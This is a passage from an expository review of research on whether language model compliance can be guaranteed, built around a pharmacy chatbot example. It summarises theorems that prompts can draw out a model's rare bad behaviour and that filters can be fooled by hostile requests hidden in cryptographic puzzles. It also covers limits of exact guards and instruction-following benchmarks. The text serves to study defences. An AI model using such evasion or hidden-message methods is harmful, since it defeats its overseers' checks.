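Even perfect preference training only makes a forbidden answer less likely, not impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain conditions some prompt will make such rare behaviour likely again.

Their framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and measures a model by its expected score. It treats the model as a mixture. If $P(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole text $s$, the premise is

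$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved one before anyone has typed a prompt. It is as if a heavily biased coin decided at the start which of two writers would produce the entire text.

Training lowers $\alpha$. But the prompt is part of the text, so it counts as evidence about which component is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a prompt $s$ are

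$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times more likely under the ill-behaved component. After six sentences the likelihood ratio is a million, so the odds are about even. After nine they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour. If better training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, three more sentences would cancel the improvement.

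The theorem needs two further conditions. After every possible prompt, the ill-behaved component must have an expected score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number. The two components must also stay distinguishable, which means that in text written by the ill-behaved one, the logarithm of $P_-/P_+$ grows on average by more than a fixed amount $d$ per sentence. If the average text reaches a certain ratio, at least one text does, and that text can serve as the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

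$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. In the example $d$ is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 the formula gives nine sentences.

Under similar assumptions, some common defences only increase the prompt length required. A well-behaved system message shifts the odds towards good behaviour, but a user can outweigh it with a prompt whose length grows roughly in proportion to the message. If the software writes $n$ answers and returns the best, the user needs another $(\log n)/d$ sentences, which is three more for 1,000 answers in the example.

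It is uncertain how well real models fit these conditions. Wolf and colleagues point out that anyone can split a model's distribution into components, for instance by the source of the training text. The other two conditions are more demanding, and a positive probability of bad behaviour is not enough for the theorem. For example, if a chatbot breaks its rule at random in one answer in a million, whatever anyone types, no prompt can raise the probability of a bad answer. This chatbot has no ill-behaved component of the required kind, because such a component would keep producing bad answers. The chatbot gives a run of $n$ bad answers a probability of only $10^{-6n}$, which soon falls below any fixed weight $\alpha$.

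The same logic applies to a model with a proved worst-case bound. If no prompt can make bad behaviour likely, the model can't contain a component that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't establish which models contain such a component.

The researchers could not extract the components of a real model, so they used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to show the opposite of the original's behaviour on traits such as agreeableness, and found that the two models stayed distinguishable as the text grew longer. From the fitted values of $\alpha$ and $d$, they calculated that about three sentences should switch the original model to the opposite behaviour, close to what they observed. They also estimated that $d$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that preference training may make bad behaviour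 rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour. The measurements agree with the theory, but a model that was not a mixture might respond to prompts similarly.

Limiting message length, a defence the paper mentions, may fail because the formula gives only a sufficient prompt length, and a shorter prompt may also work.

The theorem is about what the model writes, so it doesn't contradict methods that limit what the system returns. Constrained decoding and VALID both cap the probability of returning a given forbidden text, whatever the prompt and the weights of the components. VALID can also decline to answer, whereas a system that returns the best of $n$ answers must return a bad one if all $n$ are bad.

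### When an exact guard exists

The pharmacy could accept that its model is unreliable and rely on the guard instead. In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a guard can be error-free.

The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes a text. The guard may itself be a language model. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden text, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard can block everything. The paper also assumes that the language model can produce every finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices.

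Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can take any text and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose a program can decide whether the policy forbids any given text. The guard can then run that program. Conversely, suppose there is an exact guard, and let $w$ be any text. A program can try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces $w$, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. The program then passes $w$ and that prompt to the guard. Because the guard is exact, its output correctly shows whether the policy forbids $w$, so the program decides the policy.

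Any guard for an undecidable policy is wrong on infinitely many texts. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a program could decide the policy by combining the guard with a list of corrections. A guard that blocks all forbidden texts must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues prove that even a guard that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

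Undecidable policies are easy to find when a chatbot writes code. The classic undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a policy forbids code that deletes a customer's files. For any program $Q$, a programmer can write code that runs $Q$ in isolation and then deletes the files. This code reaches the deletion only if $Q$ stops, so a guard that judged all such code correctly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic but allows all true ones is also undecidable.

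Amer and colleagues (2026) credit part of this to Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who used Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost any question about what a program does. They concluded that no program can decide which outputs describing programs are permissible. They also showed that censorship can fail for short outputs if the recipient knows how to decode them. Amer and colleagues add that every decidable policy has an exact guard, and they extend the argument from programs to truth.

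None of this settles whether the ban on dosing advice is decidable, because nobody has defined exactly which texts it forbids. If the pharmacy defined dosing advice as whatever a particular classifier flags, the policy would be decidable and the classifier would enforce it exactly, but the classifier might still pass the sentence about breakfast and bedtime. The paper proves that no program can decide which messages will lead a certain kind of reader to do harm. But that reader carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and the researchers state that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

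The pharmacy's chatbot also falls outside the main assumption because it stops at 100 words. Only finitely many texts are that short, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists, and a guard could look up each answer in it. But with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about $10^{541}$ texts of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to write or store the table. For an undecidable policy, no single procedure can produce a correct guard for every length limit. The theorem doesn't rule out an exact guard for this chatbot, but it doesn't give the engineer a practical way to build one.

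A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. For any source of outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else lets no forbidden text through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues use this construction to show that their theorem puts no lower limit on a guard's average error. The theorem therefore does not affect the statistical bounds from testing.

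A low average error doesn't limit the damage from attackers, even when the policy is decidable. If attackers account for 1% of uses, succeed one time in ten and cause at least €1,000 of harm each time, the expected loss is at least €1 per use, however well the guard does on ordinary outputs. The researchers recommend that a rule about meaning specify the tolerated error rate, the use and the adversary, which is close to what the pharmacy would write in its safety case.

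A deployer who cares only about forbidden outputs might choose a guard that blocks too much, but Amer and colleagues warn that blocking answers can also do harm. If the pharmacy's guard stopped every answer that mentioned a dose, it might withhold the advice to call a doctor after an overdose. A buyer also can't rely on an automatic check of the guard. If the policy forbids infinitely many texts, no program can determine for every possible guard whether it is sound, though somebody may still prove that a particular guard is.

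Actions are easier to guard than texts. Suppose a pharmacy lets an agent place orders with suppliers. No program can determine from the text of every possible program whether running it will lead to a forbidden order. But a monitor that checks each order before it goes out can stop every forbidden order and no others, provided the pharmacy has a definite list of forbidden orders and the agent cannot bypass the monitor.

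### Guards with limited computing time

Even where an exact guard exists, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies guards with limited computing time, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read a prompt before it reaches the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which their creator can make quickly but which take anyone else a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known puzzle the solver has to find

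$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers assume that without the primes the solver must square $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and that extra processors don't help. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver squares ten times, keeps the remainder after division by 77 each time, and arrives at 16. The creator knows the primes and therefore knows that the powers of 2 repeat every $6 \times 10 = 60$ steps. The exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and $2^4$ is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes.

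Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of hostile prompts such that the model responds harmfully to the hostile prompts and no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones. The hostile request is hidden inside an ordinary-looking prompt, and only the model has enough time to decode it. Two further theorems cover filters that run longer, for any polynomial amount of time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys.

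The main theorem concerns a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. The researchers concede that such a model may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone when nobody has examined the model behind it, though it isn't evidence that commonly used models behave like the one in the theorem.

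The main theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a deployer with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. But some guards are as large as the model they check. In the IH-Challenge experiments, for example, the model that wrote each answer also inspected it. The theorem does not cover such a guard, which sees the answer as well as the prompt.

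A separate theorem covers guards that check a model's outputs. For every model, there is a second model whose outputs count as harmful but can't be distinguished from the first model's by any efficient guard, even one that runs for longer than the model. The researchers construct the measure of harm along with the second model, and neither that model nor the guard has access to it. They note that a guard is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

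Dosing advice is probably one of the easier cases. It can mislead an ordinary customer only if she understands it, so a reader with similar knowledge should usually be able to recognise it. The cryptographic theorems are about different cases, such as a customer who has agreed on a code with whoever built the model.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no method of building efficient external filters will work for every possible model and every kind of harm. They go further than the theorems support when they conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that good judgement has to be part of the model itself.

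### Learning a rule without knowing it

If the model itself has to make the judgement, the developer wants to know when it has learned enough. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) ask in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* when a learner can establish from its data that it has learned enough.

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a learner that sees examples, one after another, from an unknown set of valid texts. The learner has a collection of candidate sets, one of which is correct, and must reach a point after which it produces only new, valid texts. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection, but the learner may never detect that it has reached that point.

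Mansouri and colleagues call generation certifiable if the learner will at some point declare its output valid, and never does so wrongly. To be sure, it must keep to texts that belong to every candidate consistent with the examples so far. They prove that this is possible exactly when each candidate $K$ contains some finite set of examples $T_K$ for which

$$\bigcap_{L \,:\, T_K \subseteq L} L \quad \text{is infinite}$$

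In words, the candidates that contain all of $T_K$ must have infinitely many texts in common.

One of the paper's examples uses numbers in place of texts. Each candidate contains every positive whole number except one, and the learner always guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. If the missing number is 4, the learner settles on the right answer once 1, 2 and 3 have appeared. But it can never be certain of that answer, because after any finite number of examples, any unseen number could be the missing one. It can be certain only that the numbers it has already seen are included.

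If the learner can ask whether a particular number is valid, it will eventually ask about 4, and the answer "no" will show which number is missing. But suppose the collection also includes the set with no number missing. If that is the right set, every answer is "yes", and no finite number of such answers rules out a gap further on. This collection is not certifiable by the paper's criterion for learners that ask questions. The engineer who tests the pharmacy's chatbot has a similar problem, however many clean answers she collects.

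The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't apply to a learner that accepts a 5% risk of being wrong. It also doesn't address whether a computer could carry out the procedure. Real language models don't learn by eliminating candidates from a known list.

A finite collection is always certifiable after one well-chosen example. If all the candidates in a collection have infinitely many texts in common, the learner can certify those texts without any examples. For example, the pharmacy might not know exactly where dosing advice begins, but every reasonable version of its rule would allow an answer about opening hours. A chatbot that gave only such answers would be safe under every version, but it would leave many customers without help.

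### Guarantees for a named rule

A deployer can accept all four arguments and still guarantee that a model's output follows a definite rule. Constrained decoding enforces the pharmacy's ban on listed names even when a prompt brings out the model's worst behaviour. The ban is decidable, and Amer and colleagues use banned phrasings as an example of a policy with an exact guard. An automaton checks a text in one step per character, so the argument that an efficient guard may not exist doesn't apply. The limits on certification don't apply either, because the pharmacy wrote the rule down and nobody has to infer it from examples.

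This guarantee covers only the exact strings on the list. For dosing advice, the pharmacy can guarantee a substitute, such as restricting the model to approved answers, but a person then has to judge whether that does what the manager wanted.

The four arguments show that nobody can promise exact guards for rules about meaning in general. They don't prove that an exact guard against dosing advice is impossible for a chatbot limited to 100 words, but anyone who promises one would first have to define dosing advice precisely, and then prove that the guard recognises all of it and nothing else.

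## Does trained compliance carry over to new rules and wordings?

Nobody can promise the pharmacy an exact guard against dosing advice, so it relies on a chatbot that was trained on other people's instructions. The chatbot's developer never saw the pharmacy's rules or its customers' questions. The case for training therefore depends on whether compliance carries over from the constraints used in training to new ones, from one wording to another, and from short prompts to long conversations.

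### New constraints

In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while many far smaller models did well on IFEval's familiar constraints. Some of that gap may exist because IFBench's constraints are harder, but training on similar constraints also matters. In Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiment, compliance rose most in the group of test constraints that included near-copies of training constraints.

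IFBench's 58 constraints are now public too, so a developer can write training prompts and a test program for each. A later model that scores well on IFBench may have learned to follow unfamiliar constraints, or it may have been trained on these 58. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what training data the developer used.

Some evidence of carry-over comes from Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MulDimIF*. They trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on 7,906 instructions, using GRPO and a reward equal to the number of constraints met. Compliance rose on their own test, on IFEval and on Multi-IF, which tests models over several turns. Every training example had a single turn, so the gain in later turns is evidence of carry-over. The gain on IFEval is weaker evidence because IFEval and the training data both include word limits, keywords and punctuation rules.

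Ye and colleagues also found that the largest weight changes were in the attention modules, which control how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a few example prompts, the words that stated a constraint had more influence on the answer after training. A few examples can't establish that this holds widely, but if it does, training partly taught the models to give constraints more influence, which should help with new constraints too.

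A model can also fail on a simple rule while doing well on most others. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 constraints of the kind a business might set for a marketing email and tested seven models on them. Qwen3-8B met each of 17 constraints in more than 90% of its answers, but when asked for lists that used only dashes, it complied in just 34%. The rate for that rule was 7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. One possible reason is that IFEval asks for bullet points marked with asterisks, so a model trained on that rule might use asterisks here too. Purpura and colleagues did not test this explanation.

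The tested rule most similar to the pharmacy's list of names was a ban on given keywords. Compliance with it ranged from 75% for Mixtral-8x7B to almost 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pharmacy should therefore test the rule it intends to use rather than rely on the model's average on other rules.

### New wordings

A model may follow a constraint in one wording and break it in another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with IFEval++, an extension of IFEval. A language model wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three slightly change the limit or the task. If the original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, a variant may ask for around 450. Another model, which could read the test programs' code, filtered out faulty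 variants.

Each case now has ten prompts and gets the score

$$\text{reliable@}10 = \prod_{j=1}^{10} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $j$ meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. One failure in ten therefore reduces the score for the whole case to 0.

All 46 models that Dong and colleagues tested scored lower on this measure than on IFEval. The table shows percentages for four of them. The last column is the calculated chance that all ten prompts would pass if each passed independently at the model's IFEval rate.

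| Model | IFEval | All ten pass | Relative drop | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8 | 0.4 |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. Some drop is unavoidable because a case counts as failed if even one of its ten prompts fails. All four models scored much better than the last column, so their failures were concentrated in certain cases. GPT-5 failed about a fifth of the cases, but if each of those cases contained only one bad answer, it would have failed only about 2% of all the prompts.

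The score also mixes changes of wording with changes of task. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, the original and all three variants with extra instructions in 86.5%, and the original and all three variants with changed limits or tasks in 88.7%. Most of the models also did best on rephrasings. For the pharmacy, changes in the task matter more than rephrased rules, because it writes its rules once and can test that wording, but it can't control what customers ask.

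In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit in 48 prompts, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, as a minimum, a maximum or an approximate target. Qwen3-8B's compliance rose and fell sharply between neighbouring limits, and a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts.

They then tried several remedies, with mixed results:

- Predicting failures in advance would let a deployer choose a safer prompt. The measure here was the chance that a method ranks a prompt the model will follow above one it won't, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.52 to 0.55. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.76, which is still too unreliable to depend on.
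- Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a general instruction dataset slightly lowered its score. Training on further variants of IFEval prompts raised it to more than 45%. The researchers removed only exact copies of test prompts from that data, though, so much of the gain may come from practice on close relatives.
- Rejection sampling worked best. With three answers per prompt to choose from, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model without this help. The gains levelled off at around 12 answers.

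Rejection sampling catches bad answers after the model has written them, but it doesn't make the model better at following new wordings. The experiment also assumed a program that always recognises a good answer. The pharmacy has such a program for its word limit but not for dosing advice.

Some of these variants change the requirement, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the requirement fixed in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They wrote 100 short questions, each needing an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and stated the count in different ways. Up to thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered each version three times. The table gives the main results for eleven of the models. $N$ is the required number of words.

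| Wording | Compliance (%) | Average error (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly $N$ words | 49.5 | 0.71 |
| Do not use more or fewer than $N$ words | 39.0 | 1.00 |
| Never use more or fewer than $N$ words | 40.8 | 0.91 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than $N$ | 28.9 | 2.96 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly $N$ words | 46.9 | 0.83 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly $N$ words | 50.1 | 0.67 |

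The last two wordings are negative but did about as well as the plain one, so models don't handle every negative instruction badly. Zhan and colleagues also tried other positive wordings on nine models. A longer positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end lowered it to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. Sentence length and the position of the number therefore seem to matter as well as negation.

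The models behaved quite differently from one wording to another, even when all the human readers in a check understood those wordings to mean an exact count.

The wording also changed which model ranked first. Claude Opus 4.8 led with the plain instruction, but when the instruction was to use no word count except $N$, Opus fell to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led. That wording reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models that were not tied. A buyer who compares models on a test with a single wording may pick the one that suits that wording.

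These results come from very short answers, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so the effect may be smaller for a model that can count its words before answering. The wording with "avoid" also did worst when a keyword had to appear exactly once and when the answer had to have 8 to 12 words. But the effect was in a different direction when the answer had to be valid JSON. So no single way of wording works best for every rule, and the pharmacy would have to test several wordings of its own rule.

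Compliance also varies with how the constraints are presented. Ye and colleagues gave some constraints as a numbered list, worked others into the sentence, and put three worked examples before a third set. Across the 18 models they tested, average compliance was about 63% with examples, 57% with lists and 52% with constraints in the sentence.

### More constraints and longer conversations

Ye and colleagues sort their test instructions into four levels. Level I has one or two constraints of a single type, and Level IV has four to eight constraints of four types. Average accuracy fell from 80.82% at Level I to 36.76% at Level IV. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, fell from 82.67% to 55.00%. The models tested are older ones, the newest being the Qwen3 family.

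Much of this fall is expected because an answer succeeds only if it meets every constraint, and Level IV has more of them. If the typical number of constraints is in the middle of each range, Level IV has about four times as many as Level I. If answers met each Level I-sized set of constraints independently, they would meet all four sets about 43% of the time. The actual figure is six percentage points lower, so the constraints may also interfere with each other, but most of the decline would occur even if they didn't.

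Purpura and colleagues tested models on prompts with up to 20 constraints and varied the order of the constraints. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with those near the end. Compliance dropped for nearly all the models when prompts had more than 15 constraints.

That drop may have more to do with conflicts between constraints than with how many there are. All the constraints came from a pool of 21, so a prompt with more than 15 of them contains most of the pairs that are hard to combine. For example, one constraint requires a special marker at the beginning and another requires the answer in JSON, and Qwen3-8B tended to follow one and violate the other. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer that met a constraint at least halfway counted as compliant.

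In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a coding agent that reads a file of project rules at the start of each session, and a rule's position in the file made no detectable difference to compliance. The rule required a fixed comment at the top of every function the agent wrote or changed. Without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 60% to 68% of functions, whether the file had 25 lines or 500 and wherever the rule appeared. Adding a contradictory rule in a second file had no visible effect, as compliance was 64.1% with it and 63.7% without it.

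McMillan's experiment could have missed position effects smaller than about six points. It also tested one easy rule surrounded by project information, while Purpura and colleagues applied many rules at once to one short text. A pharmacy with three rules can probably worry less about their order than about whether the model keeps following them as a conversation goes on.

McMillan did find a decline within sessions. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the comment fell by 5.6% on average. If compliance started at 80%, it would fall to about 69% after ten more functions at that rate. But the decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so it needs independent replication.

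The kind of task made a larger difference. When the agent built a new page, 71.3% of functions had the comment, compared with 45.1% when it reworked an existing layout. Only one of the five tasks involved changing existing code, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

A model's own earlier answers in a chat can make it less likely to follow an instruction. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University (2026) built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns around a single instruction, such as answering in bullet points. The earlier replies followed the instruction in some conversations and broke it in others. Compliance in the final answer was much higher when the earlier replies had followed it. The smaller models continued a pattern from earlier replies even when the conversation did not include the instruction.

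Another experiment placed one bad reply five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation. Gemma 2 27B then followed the instruction in 73.9% of 10-turn conversations, 33.6% of 25-turn ones and 31.8% of 50-turn ones. Most of the decline came from style rules, where compliance fell from 83.9% to 1.5%. For security and alignment rules, which were mostly bans on certain words, it fell only from 65.3% to 58.0%. That seems only weakly reassuring for the pharmacy's list of names, because a model can often keep a ban by accident, since most answers wouldn't contain the word anyway. The smaller Gemma 7B showed no decline with length, staying between 55% and 58%.

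For the larger model, repeating the instruction after each bad reply raised compliance at 50 turns to 76.4%. Changing the model's attention worked slightly better. The method computes attention separately over the instruction and over the rest of the conversation, and then combines the results:

$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{instr}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{context}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the instruction gets 60% of the weight no matter how long the conversation becomes. Average compliance across the three lengths rose from 46.4% to 83.1%, the 79% relative improvement Robinette and colleagues report. In Gemma 7B, however, the same change lowered average compliance from 56.7% to 41.0%.

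These conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so they show the effects of many turns and bad examples, but not of contexts with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The tests also left out system messages, where the pharmacy would put its rules. Still, repeating the rules with every customer message is easy, and compliance in these tests was highest when the instruction appeared in every turn and the earlier replies had followed it.

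### Reasoning

Training a model to reason at length makes it better at mathematics, but it may weaken instruction following. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) made 420 prompts by adding one to three checkable constraints to mathematics problems. The constraints were familiar, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of its answers.

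The researchers trained several Qwen2.5 models themselves to test whether reasoning training was the cause. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter general model.

| Training | All constraints met (%) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitation of long reasoning traces | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
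| The same, plus a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Compliance fell by half in this model while its mathematics score more than doubled. But the other three models complied with at most nine fewer of the 420 prompts, and compliance was low in all four before training. The training rewarded correct answers but never rewarded following a constraint. The experiment shows that training for one goal can make a model worse at another, but it doesn't establish a general conflict between reasoning and obedience.

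Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A smaller model trained with answers capped at about 1,000 tokens met all the constraints in 19.1% of answers, compared with 14.3% when the cap was about 8,000, but its mathematics score was 11 points lower.

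Results are more favourable for models that can switch reasoning on and off. In Ye and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's overall compliance from 58.9% to 66.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from harder instructions, with compliance rising 12 points at Level IV and about one point at Level I. Among Llama models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the 70-billion-parameter version did better than the ordinary Llama of the same size, but the 8-billion-parameter version did worse.

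On IFEval++, more reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, though it hurt Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3 70B, which did not use reasoning, had the best score of any open model. Purpura and colleagues found that their two reasoning models declined most sharply beyond 15 constraints, but both models were small, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that may have lowered compliance.

Newer systems provide further, weak evidence that reasoning improves compliance. McMillan's agent complied in 54.9% of functions when it used Claude Opus 4.6 and in 82.0% when it used Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of the software, which turned on extended thinking by default, so the gain could come from the model, the thinking or the software. The 82.0% also excludes sessions in which Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code.

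Including reasoning in constraint training may help most with new rules. Pyatkin and colleagues got their best IFBench scores from models that reasoned before answering, but those models also started as base models with no instruction training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Yakovleva and colleagues trained a model to review and revise drafts, which helped only with the kinds of constraint used in training.

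### What would settle the question

The most useful test would use constraints that no developer has seen. An independent evaluator could write them, keep them secret and compare scores on them with scores on a published list such as IFBench. To check that the two lists are equally hard, the evaluator would also test a model that predates both. Suppose the older model scores 45% on each list, and a new one scores 85% on the published list and 60% on the secret one. Then 15 of the 40 points gained on IFBench would reflect skill that carries over, and the other 25 would probably reflect practice. The evaluator would have to replace the constraints regularly, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the prompts to its developer.

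A test should present each constraint in several wordings, alone and with other constraints, and both early and late in a conversation. As in IFEval++, a model would get credit only if it passed every version. Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the compliance rate for the worst wording alongside the average, which would help a deployer who can choose the wording. The evaluator should also send the same version repeatedly, because a model that randomly fails one answer in twenty would often fail at least one of ten versions even if wording made no difference.

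Testing the model without the instruction also matters, because it shows whether the instruction changed the behavior. McMillan's agent never wrote the comment unless the rule was present, so every comment was a response to the rule. All seven of Purpura and colleagues' models scored 99% or more on a rule against contradicting themselves, but they might have done so without being told. For the pharmacy's third rule, the evaluator would need to measure how often the chatbot gives dosing advice when nothing forbids it, and would need people to judge the answers. The wording tests described here cover only checkable constraints.

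The number of constraints limits what such a test can show, however many prompts it has. IFBench has 300 prompts but only 58 constraints. By the zero-failure formula, a model that met all 58 in every version could still fail on up to about 5% of new constraints. Even that limit would hold only if the 58 were a random sample of the rules people set.

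## Does passing the check mean the instruction was followed?

A secret test could show that compliance carries over to new constraints, but a program or a judge would still have to score the answers. Rewards, benchmarks and certificates all depend on such a check, which is only a stand-in for what the instruction means. The check and the rule are almost the same for the pharmacy's list of names, but they can differ a lot for dosing advice. The pharmacy doesn't want customers to learn from the chatbot how much medicine to take or when, and the engineer has to turn that wish into a check she can run on every answer.

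### Three checks for dosing advice

The simplest check blocks any answer containing a digit or the word "tablet" or "dose". It passes the sentence about breakfast and bedtime but blocks "Check the dose on the label".

A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to flag the breakfast sentence. But if it is given only the answer, like the guides used for certificates, it will probably pass "Yes, that's fine" even when the question was about taking two more painkillers tonight, which makes the answer dosing advice.

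A model judge can read the rule, the question and the answer together, so it should catch both. Suppose the chatbot instead writes, "I can't advise you on doses, but the leaflet tells adults to take two every six hours." A judge may accept this as a quotation with a proper disclaimer. The pharmacist would object, since the customer now knows how many to take. The rule is partly at fault, because "give no dosing advice" doesn't specify whether quoting a leaflet counts.

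### How well model judges recognise violations

Researchers mostly rely on model judges to check constraints on meaning, and several teams have compared the judges' verdicts with those of human readers. In *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled whether responses met each constraint, and a third checked the labels. The paper's three human-labelled sets cover 4,115 constraints, of which the responses broke 955. The table gives each judge's F1 scores as a range across the three sets and, for the first four judges, across two ways of prompting.

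| Judge | F1 for constraints followed | F1 for constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.89–0.95 | 0.66–0.81 |
| o4-mini | 0.89–0.94 | 0.60–0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.52–0.69 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.86–0.92 | 0.57–0.72 |
| IF-CRITIC, trained for this task | 0.93–0.94 | 0.74–0.81 |

All five were worse at recognising broken constraints, the ones the pharmacy cares about. An F1 of 0.7 could mean that a judge finds 70% of violations and that 70% of its objections are correct.

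*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only criteria on which four judge models had initially disagreed. If the four agreed after judging each criterion again separately, the case went into an easy set. Otherwise, two reasoning models reviewed the arguments, and the case went into a hard set if those two agreed. On the hard set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3% and o3 reached 84.8%, though o3 was one of the two models that had decided the labels.

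Judges do better on ordinary cases, which this selection removed. When all four judges agreed, their verdict matched human labels 96.6% of the time. The benchmark's own labels matched human judgement in only 85.0% of a sample of 160.

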